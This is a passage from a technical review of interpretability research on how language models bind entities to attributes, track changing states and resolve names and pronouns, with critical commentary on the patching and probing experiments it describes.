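|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The main experiments used three entities and four relations, which gives twelve cells. Dai and colleagues created texts in five domains, including cities, jobs and family relations, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as short stories. They used partial least squares to predict both numbers from the activation at each attribute. In layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough to predict them almost perfectly. On a plot of the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

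The method could also predict other increasing sequences, such as 1, 5, 30, 100, in place of 1, 2, 3, 4. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations encode order instead of exact numbers. The evidence would be stronger if the method failed on a scrambled sequence such as 1, 30, 5, 100, since a linear method can often fit any four numbers to four well-separated clusters.

The causal tests used the question "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which does not name the relation, so the model has to infer from Perm that the relation is current home. Dai and colleagues moved the activation at "Berlin" across the plane of the grid, toward 10,000 sampled points. The score for "Berlin" was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the center. Disturbing the activations within the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while similar changes in random directions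 had little effect.

They propose that the model takes the relation number from "Perm" and the entity number from "Jose", combines them at the last token, and looks up the attribute in the matching cell. In the restaurant stories, a character's number and a container's number similarly formed the address. Shifting the relation number at the example city by one lowered the score for the original answer and raised it for the attribute in the next column. Shifting the entity number at the person's name did the same for the attribute in the next row.

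Shuffled texts help show whether the relation number records a relation's place within each description or the order in which it first appeared in the text. Dai and colleagues kept the order of the relations in the first person's description and changed it in the others. For example, the favorite city might come third for Sean, who is described first, and first for Jose. Jose's favorite city would then be in column 1 under the first reading and column 3 under the second. A projection fitted to shuffled texts predicted the original numbering in ordinary texts with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. This favors numbering by first appearance in the text, although entity numbers may account for part of the score because the shuffling does not affect them.

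But meaning also influences an attribute's column, so the relation number doesn't depend only on order. In another test, Dai and colleagues varied which of a person's four relations had similar meanings. Attributes with similar relations, such as a job someone hates and a job they dislike, were close together in the grid.

The grid also differs between domains. Directions fitted to texts about cities did not reliably recover the numbers in texts about jobs. Adding the average difference between the two domains improved the results, but Dai and colleagues defined a separate difference for each cell, so the correction uses the numbers that the projection is supposed to predict. A single correction for all cells would be more convincing.

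Their last test is the closest to coreference. The text says that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, then that "the person living in Singapore" is male and "the person living in Canada" is female. To connect "female" to the CEO, a reader must recognize that "the person living in Canada" and "the CEO" refer to the same person. The method predicted the entity number from the activation at "female" with an accuracy of 0.95 when the genders fitted occupational stereotypes and 0.94 when they violated them. Dai and colleagues report that this was better than the average accuracy of the earlier binding measure from propositional probes.

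The small difference suggests that stereotypes have little effect on this number. But in the example, the nurse comes before the CEO and Singapore comes before Canada in both halves of the text, so the model could give "female" the right number just by counting people again in the second half. Texts that described the person in Canada first would show whether the model had resolved the description.

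### Order of mention and the syntax tree

The evidence that models use an ordinal code is strong. The code appears in several model families and persists when token positions change, and altering it changes the model's answer. In two of the experiments, the patched model gave an answer that neither text would have produced on its own. Even in simple texts, though, the code becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists.

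None of these experiments shows that the order reflects anything in the syntax tree. The boxes are in separate clauses side by side, so no box c-commands another. The same is true of Bob and Carla in the sentences that describe their actions. The tree relation between the entities is therefore the same throughout, and a model could do these tasks perfectly without using it.

Some of the texts do change an entity's grammatical role. In one set, the list includes "The bean is sold by Person Alex" and the final phrase is "Person Alex sells the", so Alex goes from following "by" to being the subject. The step edits worked there too, so the model can retrieve the attribute even when the entity's role changes. But every person in the list has the same role, so role could not have helped the model tell them apart.

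Order of mention alone can't identify a reflexive's antecedent, which is the first person mentioned in "The brother of the king hurt himself" but the second in "Gonzo's friend voted for himself". A model could use an ordering ID to point to the brother or the friend, but it needs other information to choose the number, such as the syntax tree, the grammatical subject, or a simpler cue that usually identifies the subject.

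## What happens when there are many entities, or when their states change?

The ordering code was unreliable in the middle of a list of seven boxes, yet some models can handle many more than seven pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha define a model's limit as the smallest number of pairs at which recall falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with one pair. The median limit was 3 pairs among 17 models with training recipes from before 2023, and 16 pairs among 12 models with newer recipes. In a second set of tests, on models with up to 3 billion parameters, newer recipes had no clear advantage after adjusting for model size. The newer models must either number entities more precisely or have other ways to find the answer.

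### Three routes to an answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* presents evidence for other ways. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. A model could reach "tea" by any of three routes:

- **Positional:** Tim is in the fourth group, so the model fetches the food or drink in the fourth group.
- **Lexical:** the question contains the word "Tim", so the model fetches what stands with "Tim" in the list.
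- **Direct pointer:** an earlier step has found a signal that points to the token "tea" itself, and the model follows it. (The paper's name for this route is "reflexive", but it has nothing to do with reflexive pronouns.)

The question "Who loves tea?" shows why the direct pointer is useful. Because of causal masking, the activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, so searching the names for information about tea would fail. But the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward, first to "tea" in the list, then to "tea" in the question, and finally to the last token, where an attention head uses it to attend back to "Tim".

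All three routes normally give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers patched the last token's activation from a second text into the first:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

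If the patched activation carries "second group", the model should answer "jam", because jam is in the second group of the first text. If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

But "pie" is also the correct answer to the second text, so the patch might have transferred the answer itself instead of a pointer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with answers that did not occur in the first text, such as "cod". Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model give the absent word, but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation must have held a pointer, which works only if the first text contains a matching token.

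### Long lists

The main tests used lists of 20 groups. The researchers tested nine models on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. When the patched activation pointed to the first or last group, the positional route determined the answer almost alone. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one the positional route indicated, so the positional signal is only approximate there.

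In two models, the researchers also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups. The middle of the list became less reliable as they added groups. Padding the shorter lists with filler to make every text equally long changed the results only slightly, so the number of entities matters more than the length of the text.

Which route compensates depends on where the answer stands within its group. For a sentence like "John put the medicine in the office", the pattern is:

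| Question | Place of the answer in its group | Main route besides position |
|---|---|---|
| Who put the medicine in the office? | First | Direct pointer |
| What did John put in the office? | Middle | Both |
| Where did John put the medicine? | Last | Lexical |

Causal masking explains the pattern, since "office" can carry information about John and the medicine, but "John" can't carry information about the medicine or the office.

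Attention knockout also supports the distinction. Blocking attention from the last token to the queried word in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%, and blocking the token after that word as well lowered it to 8%. So most of the signal reaches the end of the prompt through the word in the question. The pointer has to reach that word from the list, whereas the lexical route can start from the word alone. For questions like "What is in Box A?", where the object comes before its box in the list, accuracy fell to 6% when the queried letter couldn't attend to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. For questions like "Which box is the medicine in?", accuracy was still 90% when the queried word couldn't attend to any entity in the list in any layer.

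### A formula for the mixture

The researchers combined the routes in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

    Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex[l] · 1(i = l) + w_ptr[r] · 1(i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and direct-pointer routes lead to. N is a bell curve centered on p. Its width σ depends on p, so the curve can be wider in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to one group's score, because 1(i = l) is 1 when i equals l and 0 otherwise. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as in attention.

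They patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the averages and used another 15% for the final test. They measured fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows the results on a task about musicians, by the answer's position in its group.

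| Version of the formula | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional route | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional route only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional route only, exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

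The paper reports the first row as 95% agreement with the model's next-token distributions. The formula describes averages over many texts, so this figure is not the share of individual answers it predicts correctly. Even equal probabilities for all groups score about 0.5. The comparison with an exact position also understates how well the older account fits, since a blurred position scores between 0.69 and 0.84 without the other routes. Adding those routes still improves the fit in every column, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

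The formula leaves out some interactions. When the lexical and positional routes led to nearby groups, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. The lexical signal became weaker when its group was near the one the pointer led to. The formula still fits well, perhaps because the groups are far apart in most combinations.

To make the input more like natural text, the researchers inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The mixture in Gemma 2 2B stayed much the same as the text grew tenfold, but the lexical route weakened at greater lengths. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. This could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs. The researchers deliberately chose filler that contained nothing a model might need to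 track, so the results show the effect of distance but not of having other people and objects to track.

A model that answers wrongly about a long list may still carry information about the right pair. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, trained probes on the last token of questions about eight pairs. When the models answered wrongly, the probes beat the 12.5% chance rate by an average of 19.6 percentage points across 14 models. In a related test, pushing the activation toward the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tried, by an average of 16.8 points, though it also made some correct answers wrong. The evidence comes from one artificial task, but it suggests that the right pair is sometimes available at the end of the prompt even when another pair determines the answer.

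### Information about a neighbor

The activations at one entity's tokens can also contain information about another entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and probed the ends of sentences for the characters' traits. The probes decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. The two traits lay along largely separate directions, so they describe the traits as occupying a current-entity slot and a prior-entity slot.

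A probe can find Alice's height at Bob's tokens after "Alice is tall. Bob is cool". To see whether the model uses this copy, Bogdan and Lindsey patched activations between lists in which two characters had exchanged traits. Patching those characters' own tokens changed the model's answer about who was tall, but patching the tokens of the characters who followed them had no effect. In a similar experiment, the following character's tokens did affect answers to "Who came after Alice?" The model thus uses the copy at Bob's tokens to answer a question about sequence, but not one about Alice's height.

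This limits what models can do when one word belongs to two links. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance when asked who did what to which object. Larger open models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, also made many mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each link had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded even when links shared a sentence, but the experiments don't show how.

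### Swapping two boxes

The links in all these texts stay fixed. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied what happens when the links change. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes an instruction to swap the items in R and S, followed by a question about what is in R.

A model could update its record immediately after the swap, so that R goes with the sock before the question arrives. Alternatively, it could leave the original pairs alone and apply the swap when it needs the answer. If the boxes have labels 0, 1 and 2, the second method is

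    ρ(0) = 1,  ρ(1) = 0,  ρ(2) = 2
    answer for box k = the object with label ρ(k)

For Box R, the model changes 0 to 1 and fetches the object that had label 1 from the start, the sock.

Oh and Demberg first patched individual tokens in Gemma 2 9B. Information about the sock went directly from "sock" to the end of the prompt in later layers. Information about the boxes traveled separately, through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had rewritten the pairs, we would expect information about the sock to reach the answer through an updated activation for Box R.

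Oh and Demberg also patched the period after the swap sentence and, separately, the colon after "Answer". Patching the colon had a larger effect for all three boxes, which they take as support for the second method. But the colon is the last token, and everything that influences the answer has to reach it, so either method should produce a strong effect there. The result for the period is more informative. Patching it affected only one of the boxes, whereas if that position held a complete updated record, the others should have been affected too. The model could still have stored updated pairs at other words.

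Path patching then identified five groups of attention heads. The counts are the heads left after Oh and Demberg removed those that contributed little.

| Group | Proposed role | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer retrievers | Fetch the object from its own token | 11 | 8 |
| B: dereferencers | Read the updated label and direct group A to the object | 17 | 25 |
| C: position updaters | Find the box that the swap makes relevant | 9 | 4 |
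| D: swap transmitters | Pass on information about the swap | 1 | 2 |
| E: binding anchors | Make the original label available to the later groups | 0 | 1 |

In Gemma 2 9B, these 38 of the model's 672 heads chose the right object with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads, which is close to the 0.33 expected from guessing among three objects. The circuit favors the correct object less strongly than its accuracy suggests, because that object's average lead over its competitors fell from 8.87 logits in the whole model to 2.76 in the circuit. Circuits in three other models recovered 85% to 100% of the whole model's accuracy. The Gemma 2 9B circuit has no heads in group E, perhaps because the original labels were already in the residual stream, where removing heads at that stage would not erase them.

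Oh and Demberg tested group B by replacing its attention weights with those from a text whose answer was in the first clause. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score for "rabbit", the object in the first clause of the original text, by 6.79 logits. Group B therefore helps determine which part of the text the model uses. But attention weights are tied to token positions, so copying them would redirect the model to the first clause regardless of how the heads originally selected it.

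Oh and Demberg also tested the choice itself by adapting Feng and Steinhardt's label exchange to group B's queries and keys. If the heads match labels, changing either the query or the keys alone should redirect attention, and changing both should leave it where it was. The table shows how often attention switched to the other label.

| Change | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
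|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Query | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Query and keys | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as predicted. In the Llama models, only changing the keys has an effect, and changing the query as well does not cancel it. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models match queries with keys and that Llama models carry the label mainly in the keys. But the evidence for this difference comes largely from Gemma 2 9B, because the effects in Gemma 3 12B are close to those of a random direction.

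### Adding and removing objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* used seven boxes and several changes to their contents, such as putting a watch into Box 1, removing a jar from Box 2 or moving an apple from one box to another. The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the last token before the answer. Global probes predicted which box an object was in, and local probes predicted whether it was in the box the question was about. For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5).

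Next, the researchers looked for intermediate states of the queried box. A model that applied the changes one after another should represent earlier states in earlier layers. The probes detected no such sequence, so the model appears to collect the relevant changes in parallel once it has identified the queried box.

Models can learn to combine changes step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe how a transformer can combine a series of permutations, or reorderings, in pairs:

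    a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

One layer combines neighboring pairs of changes, the next combines pairs of those results, and so on. Eight changes therefore need only three rounds. The 2026 study attributes the difference between these results and its own to the texts used. An instruction like "Put the watch into Box 1" names the object, so a model can find the watch without working out what was in the box before.

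Naming cannot be the whole explanation, because Oh and Demberg's swap sentence names only the boxes, and their models still seemed to work out the result of the swap only when they reached the question. But a single swap requires only one exchange of labels. Several swaps affecting the same box would be a harder test of whether a model can manage without an updated record, because it would have to combine the exchanges in the right order.

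CodeLlama-13B handled added objects simply, passing a new object's position to its later attention heads through the same subspace as an original object's position. It handled removals less well. Probes could tell that a particular object had left a particular box from the activations at either the object or the box's number, but erasing this information changed the answer only when done at the object. The researchers infer that the model marks the object as removed without restricting the mark to one box.

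If so, the model should make specific mistakes. The researchers wrote 300 texts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

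The first instruction is odd, and a reader might think it means the hat should be removed. The pills are a better test because the instruction clearly leaves the pill in Box 3. In both models, erasing the removal mark in the best layer restored the missing object in about three quarters of the failures with pills. Llama-3.1-70B's 1% on the last test suggests that the larger model also accounts for the order of events, at least when an object returns.

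The swap and removal studies suggest that the model works out the answer on demand. It stores the original pairs and some information about each change, but no probe or patch found a complete updated record. It is less certain that no such record exists, because linear probes can miss information that a model stores in another form or spreads across many tokens.

### Why two entities are not enough

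An experiment with two entities cannot separate the positional, lexical and direct-pointer routes. Suppose one text says that Ann loves ale and Joe loves jam, then asks what Joe loves. A second text gives the same facts in reverse order and asks about Ann. If the last token's state is patched from the second text into the first, the lexical and pointer routes would both produce "ale". The positional route would produce "jam", which is also the answer if the patch has no effect. Each of the three routes needs its own answer, different from the unpatched one, so the text must contain at least four groups like "Ann loves ale".

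Short lists also favor the positional route, because every group in a list of two is either first or last, where the ordering signal is strongest. Using different words in the two texts, as Prakash and colleagues did with their seven boxes, favors it too. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that when the word behind the lexical route or the pointer was missing from the text, the model relied on position instead. Experiments with short lists or different words can therefore show that a model uses order of mention, but not that it uses nothing else.

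The same limit applies to a pronoun with two possible antecedents. If a patch makes a model interpret "he" as the king instead of the brother, the patched activation might encode that the king was the second person mentioned, the word "king" itself, or a pointer to that token.

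## How does a model choose the antecedent of a pronoun?

The best-known circuit for choosing between two people involves names instead of pronouns. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small, now an old model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of these sentences, the model gives the name that appears only once, here "Mary", a higher probability than the repeated name. Later studies of pronouns use the same methods and compare the attention heads they find with the ones from this study.

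### A circuit for repeated names

Wang and colleagues traced the signal backwards from the output by path patching. Their replacement activations came from sentences with the same structure and three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. They found 26 attention heads, and the main ones work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current word, provide the same signal by another route.
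2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to the queries of later heads.
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to earlier names. The altered queries steer them away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most likely words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. To check that the S-inhibition heads suppress attention to "John", they patched those heads, and the name movers then attended more to the first "John".

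The model has signals for both the word "John" and the position where it first occurred, but the position signal has the larger effect on suppression. Altering only the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Like the heads that track boxes in Llama-7B, these heads pass on a position, and the word itself is copied at the end.

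On its own, the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's average preference for "Mary", but it is not a complete account. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and for some sets the difference was as large as 87% of the original preference.

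The main heads are easy to find again. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each head's output at the last word and found the same three name-mover heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. This took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Why a repeated name is not a pronoun

The duplicate token heads attend to the earlier copy of a repeated token, even in random sequences where the tokens don't refer to anything. "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to" has no second "John", so the first step of the circuit would have nothing to detect. Repetition is a useful cue to coreference because a repeated name usually refers to the same person, but a model that relied only on this cue could not interpret pronouns.

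Grammar also favors "Mary", because Principle C rules out "John gave a drink to John" if both names refer to the same man. A model would give the same answer here whether it followed Principle C or avoided every repeated name. The two rules would give different results if a sentence before "John gave" said that Mary had a good day, because both names would then occur twice but Principle C would still exclude only John. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of such texts, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length doesn't explain the errors.

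Still, the model was right more than three quarters of the time on texts where removing all repeated names would leave no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table shows the average of logit("Mary") minus logit("John") over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Times "Mary" occurs | Whole model | Circuit alone |
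|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better than the full model, which Nainani and colleagues traced to how the circuit is tested. To isolate the circuit, researchers replace the signals along every other connection with averages. This leaves the second "John" as the only name connected to the duplicate-detecting heads, so the circuit always suppresses John. In the full model, however, one S-inhibition head splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

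This explains why the circuit succeeds, but not why the model does. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same heads with additional connections from other words. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original when "Mary" occurred twice and 85% when it occurred three times. GPT-2 Small therefore seems to have another way of telling the giver from the receiver that uses largely the same heads.

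### Choosing between "them" and "her"

Dang and colleagues studied how a model chooses a pronoun. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can write "them" for both women or "her" for one of them. They generated 300 of these plural prompts and 300 in which an object such as a bike replaced the sister. They used verbs like "wave at" and "laugh at", which do not suit objects, and kept only the plural prompts where the model predicted the plural pronoun.

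Before patching anything, the researchers measured what affects the choice of pronoun. They fitted a regression to 349 prompts that varied the second noun, the word joining the two nouns, and whether the two people had the same gender. For people of different genders, the table shows the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one, as implied by the regression coefficients. Positive values favor "them".

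| Phrase | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

People show similar preferences in psycholinguistic experiments. They use plural pronouns more readily for two entities that are of the same kind or joined by "and". The model's choice therefore depends on more than the number of entities mentioned.

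Dang and colleagues then patched activations from the bike prompts into the sister prompts and measured the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, attention affected the output directly only in layer 23. Patching individual heads and examining their attention led to a circuit with three parts:

| Heads | Proposed role | What they attend to |
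|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 6 | Interpret earlier pronouns | "Her" attends to "Mary", and "he" to "John" |
| Layer 17, head 9 | Assemble the plural entity | The last word, "at", attends to all of "Mary and her sister" |
| Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | Select the pronoun | "At" attends to "Mary" and more strongly to "sister" |

The two heads in layer 23 had the largest effects. In bike prompts, head 12 attended mainly to "Mary", the antecedent of the singular pronoun. The more these heads attended to the second noun relative to the first, the more the model favored the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 for head 12 and 0.77 for head 13. But Dang and colleagues calculated these figures from sister and bike prompts together. Replacing a sister with a bike changes both the heads' attention and the pronoun the model favors, which could produce a high correlation even if the two were unrelated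 within each kind of prompt.

They next patched the queries, keys and values of these heads separately. Changing the query at "at" made no difference, but changing the key and value at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them". In GPT-2's name circuit, by contrast, the suppression of "John" works through the query. The Qwen result fits a simple account in which the model runs the same search from the last word in both prompts and finds either a person or a bike. This account doesn't require the model to have formed a group of two people.

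Head 9 in layer 17 is thought to supply the group. Its attention depends on more than the nouns. In "Mary with her sister", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to "sister", although the plural prompts use the same nouns. In path patching, it also had the strongest effect of any earlier head on the layer 23 heads, through their value at "sister".

However, these two findings concern different positions. The attention pattern belongs to the last word, "at", and causal masking prevents anything the head writes there from reaching the earlier word "sister". The pattern may show the model selecting a phrase, but it can't explain how the head changes the value at "sister".

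Head 6 in layer 13 comes closest to linking a pronoun to its antecedent. When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of a prompt, this head attended from "them" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", especially to "and" and "sister". They estimate that the head accounts for about 25% of the probability difference, and compare it with the coreference head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT.

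That estimate does not measure the effect of linking "her" to "Mary". Both prompts are identical through "her", so in a left-to-right model the attention from "her" to "Mary" is also identical, and patching cannot change it. The reported effects come from interventions at the last word and at the word that differs between the prompts, neither of which is a pronoun. So the only evidence that the head maps pronouns to antecedents is its attention pattern.

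The attention patterns also appeared with a second sentence template ("Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at"), and Dang and colleagues found comparable circuits in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. They are uncertain whether the circuit is unique to coreference. Patching the same heads in prompts that need a plural verb or a number word instead of a pronoun could test this. The researchers also leave the role of the MLPs largely unexplored, though patching a late MLP strongly affected the answer.

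### Which pronoun for the technician?

In the prompts about Mary, either pronoun can be correct. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that establish which pronoun a person goes by. In one, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they" and the second refers to a customer as "she". The last sentence has a gap where the technician's pronoun belongs: "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

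The intended answer is "they". Trinley and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the choice of "he", "she" and "they", and considered three causes for the model's answer:

- **Binding:** the model retrieves the technician together with the pronoun the text gave, and answers "they".
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun, "she".
- **Stereotype:** the model answers with the pronoun it associates with technicians, usually "he".

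Adding the sentence about the customer reduced accuracy in all ten models tested, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 90% to 49% and Gemma-2-9B from 94% to 80%. Some models also strongly favored one pronoun. With that sentence added, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they", but only 33% when it was "he" and 24% when it was "she". OLMo-2-7B was right 99% of the time for "he" and 5% for "they".

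To find the three causes (recency, binding and stereotype) inside the models, Trinley and colleagues used boundless DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace. They built three datasets of 14,400 examples, designed so that two of the causes agree on a pronoun in the source text and the third can be tested separately. In a first search across the layers of six models, they found a subspace for every cause, with interchange intervention accuracies from 0.60 to 1.00. They then tested each trained subspace on the datasets for the other causes. The binding and stereotype subspaces tended to succeed and fail on the same data, while the recency subspaces behaved differently.

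The evidence for a separate recency subspace is weaker than these scores suggest. In the recency example, the customer in the base text is "she" and the source text contains no "she", yet the predicted answer after the patch is "she". If the model was already following recency, a patch with no effect would pass this test. In two OLMo models, the recency subspace in the transfer tests came from layer 0, where at most one round of attention has happened. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper also gives two different sets of layers for the three causes, so the depth of each cause is uncertain.

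### What the three causes explain

Trinley and colleagues next combined the causes in a formula like the one for long lists in *Mixing Mechanisms*. If binding, recency and stereotype predict the pronouns g, r and s, the score for a pronoun a is

    score(a) = w_bind · 1(a = g) + w_rec[r] · 1(a = r) + w_ster[s] · 1(a = s)

As in the earlier formula, each weight counts only when the two pronouns match, and the scores become probabilities. For five of the ten models, the table shows the Jensen–Shannon similarity between these probabilities and the model's own (1 is a perfect match).

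| Model | All three | No binding | No recency | No stereotype | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |

Across all ten models, the full formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995, which is the basis for the claim that the three causes together account for 91% to 99.5% of behavior. As with the earlier formula, the score measures similarity rather than accuracy, and high similarities are easy to reach with only three possible answers. If a model gave the pronouns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a formula that always predicted one third for each would score about 0.92. Trinley and colleagues do not report how well such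 a formula would do on their data.

They conclude that recency and stereotype explain most of the models' choices and that binding adds little. Dropping binding left the fit nearly unchanged in several models, but the comparison is uneven because recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for "he", "she" and "they", while binding has one weight for all three pronouns. The extra weights let the formula capture a model's general tendency to favor one pronoun, whatever the cause. In OLMo-2-13B, binding alone fitted better than binding, recency and stereotype together, so differences of one or two hundredths in fit are weak evidence.

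Trinley and colleagues also define "stereotype" broadly, as the pronoun a model prefers for an occupation when the text gives no other information. OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for every occupation on their list, including nurse, so its "stereotype" is a default pronoun that doesn't depend on the occupation.

### Two copying routes

Evidence from attention heads doesn't depend on the formula. Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun (concept-level copying) and heads that repeat the latest pronoun (token-level copying). They compared texts that differ only in whether the technician or the customer comes first. They identified the heads by patching 50 examples, then tested those heads by disabling them on 50 other examples.

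A few heads had large effects on the first kind of copying. Disabling 11 heads reduced OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads reduced it by only 7 points. The 16% is below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that another cue then led the model to the wrong pronoun. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 29 heads reduced accuracy from 88% to 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, disabling the selected heads had no more effect than disabling random ones.

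The second kind of copying was usually spread over many heads with small effects. OLMo-2-1B's score on this test fell from 80% to 44% only after Trinley and colleagues disabled 72 heads, and disabling 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. In two models, disabling the token-copying heads raised accuracy, from 48% to 76% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B. The gain in Qwen2.5-7B came from disabling a single head, so recency does not always depend on many heads. These gains from disabling one route are the best evidence that the two routes compete.

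However, according to Trinley and colleagues, binding and stereotype both use the first route, since both connect an occupation to a pronoun. In the example for this test, the technician's pronoun is "he", which is also the pronoun most of the models associate with technicians. A head that retrieved the stereotype would therefore pass the test, as would one that retrieved the pronoun from the text. Examples in which the technician's pronoun is "she" would distinguish the two kinds of head.

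The experiments cover at most one other person and three pronouns. They also exclude reasoning models, which Trinley and colleagues say make different mistakes and may use other mechanisms.

### Producing a pronoun and interpreting one

In all of these experiments, the text stops just before the name or pronoun, and researchers study which word the model will write next to learn how it chooses a form. A reader who meets "she" has the opposite task, because they already have the form and must work out its antecedent.

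A pronoun's form often doesn't determine its antecedent. If Qwen continues "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "her", the pronoun could mean Mary or the sister. "The technician said that she had completed the repair" is grammatical if "she" is the customer. Trinley and colleagues count "she" as an error when the technician goes by "they", but the model might be correctly referring to someone else. A model may also refer to the technician but use the wrong pronoun, such as "he", because of a stereotype.

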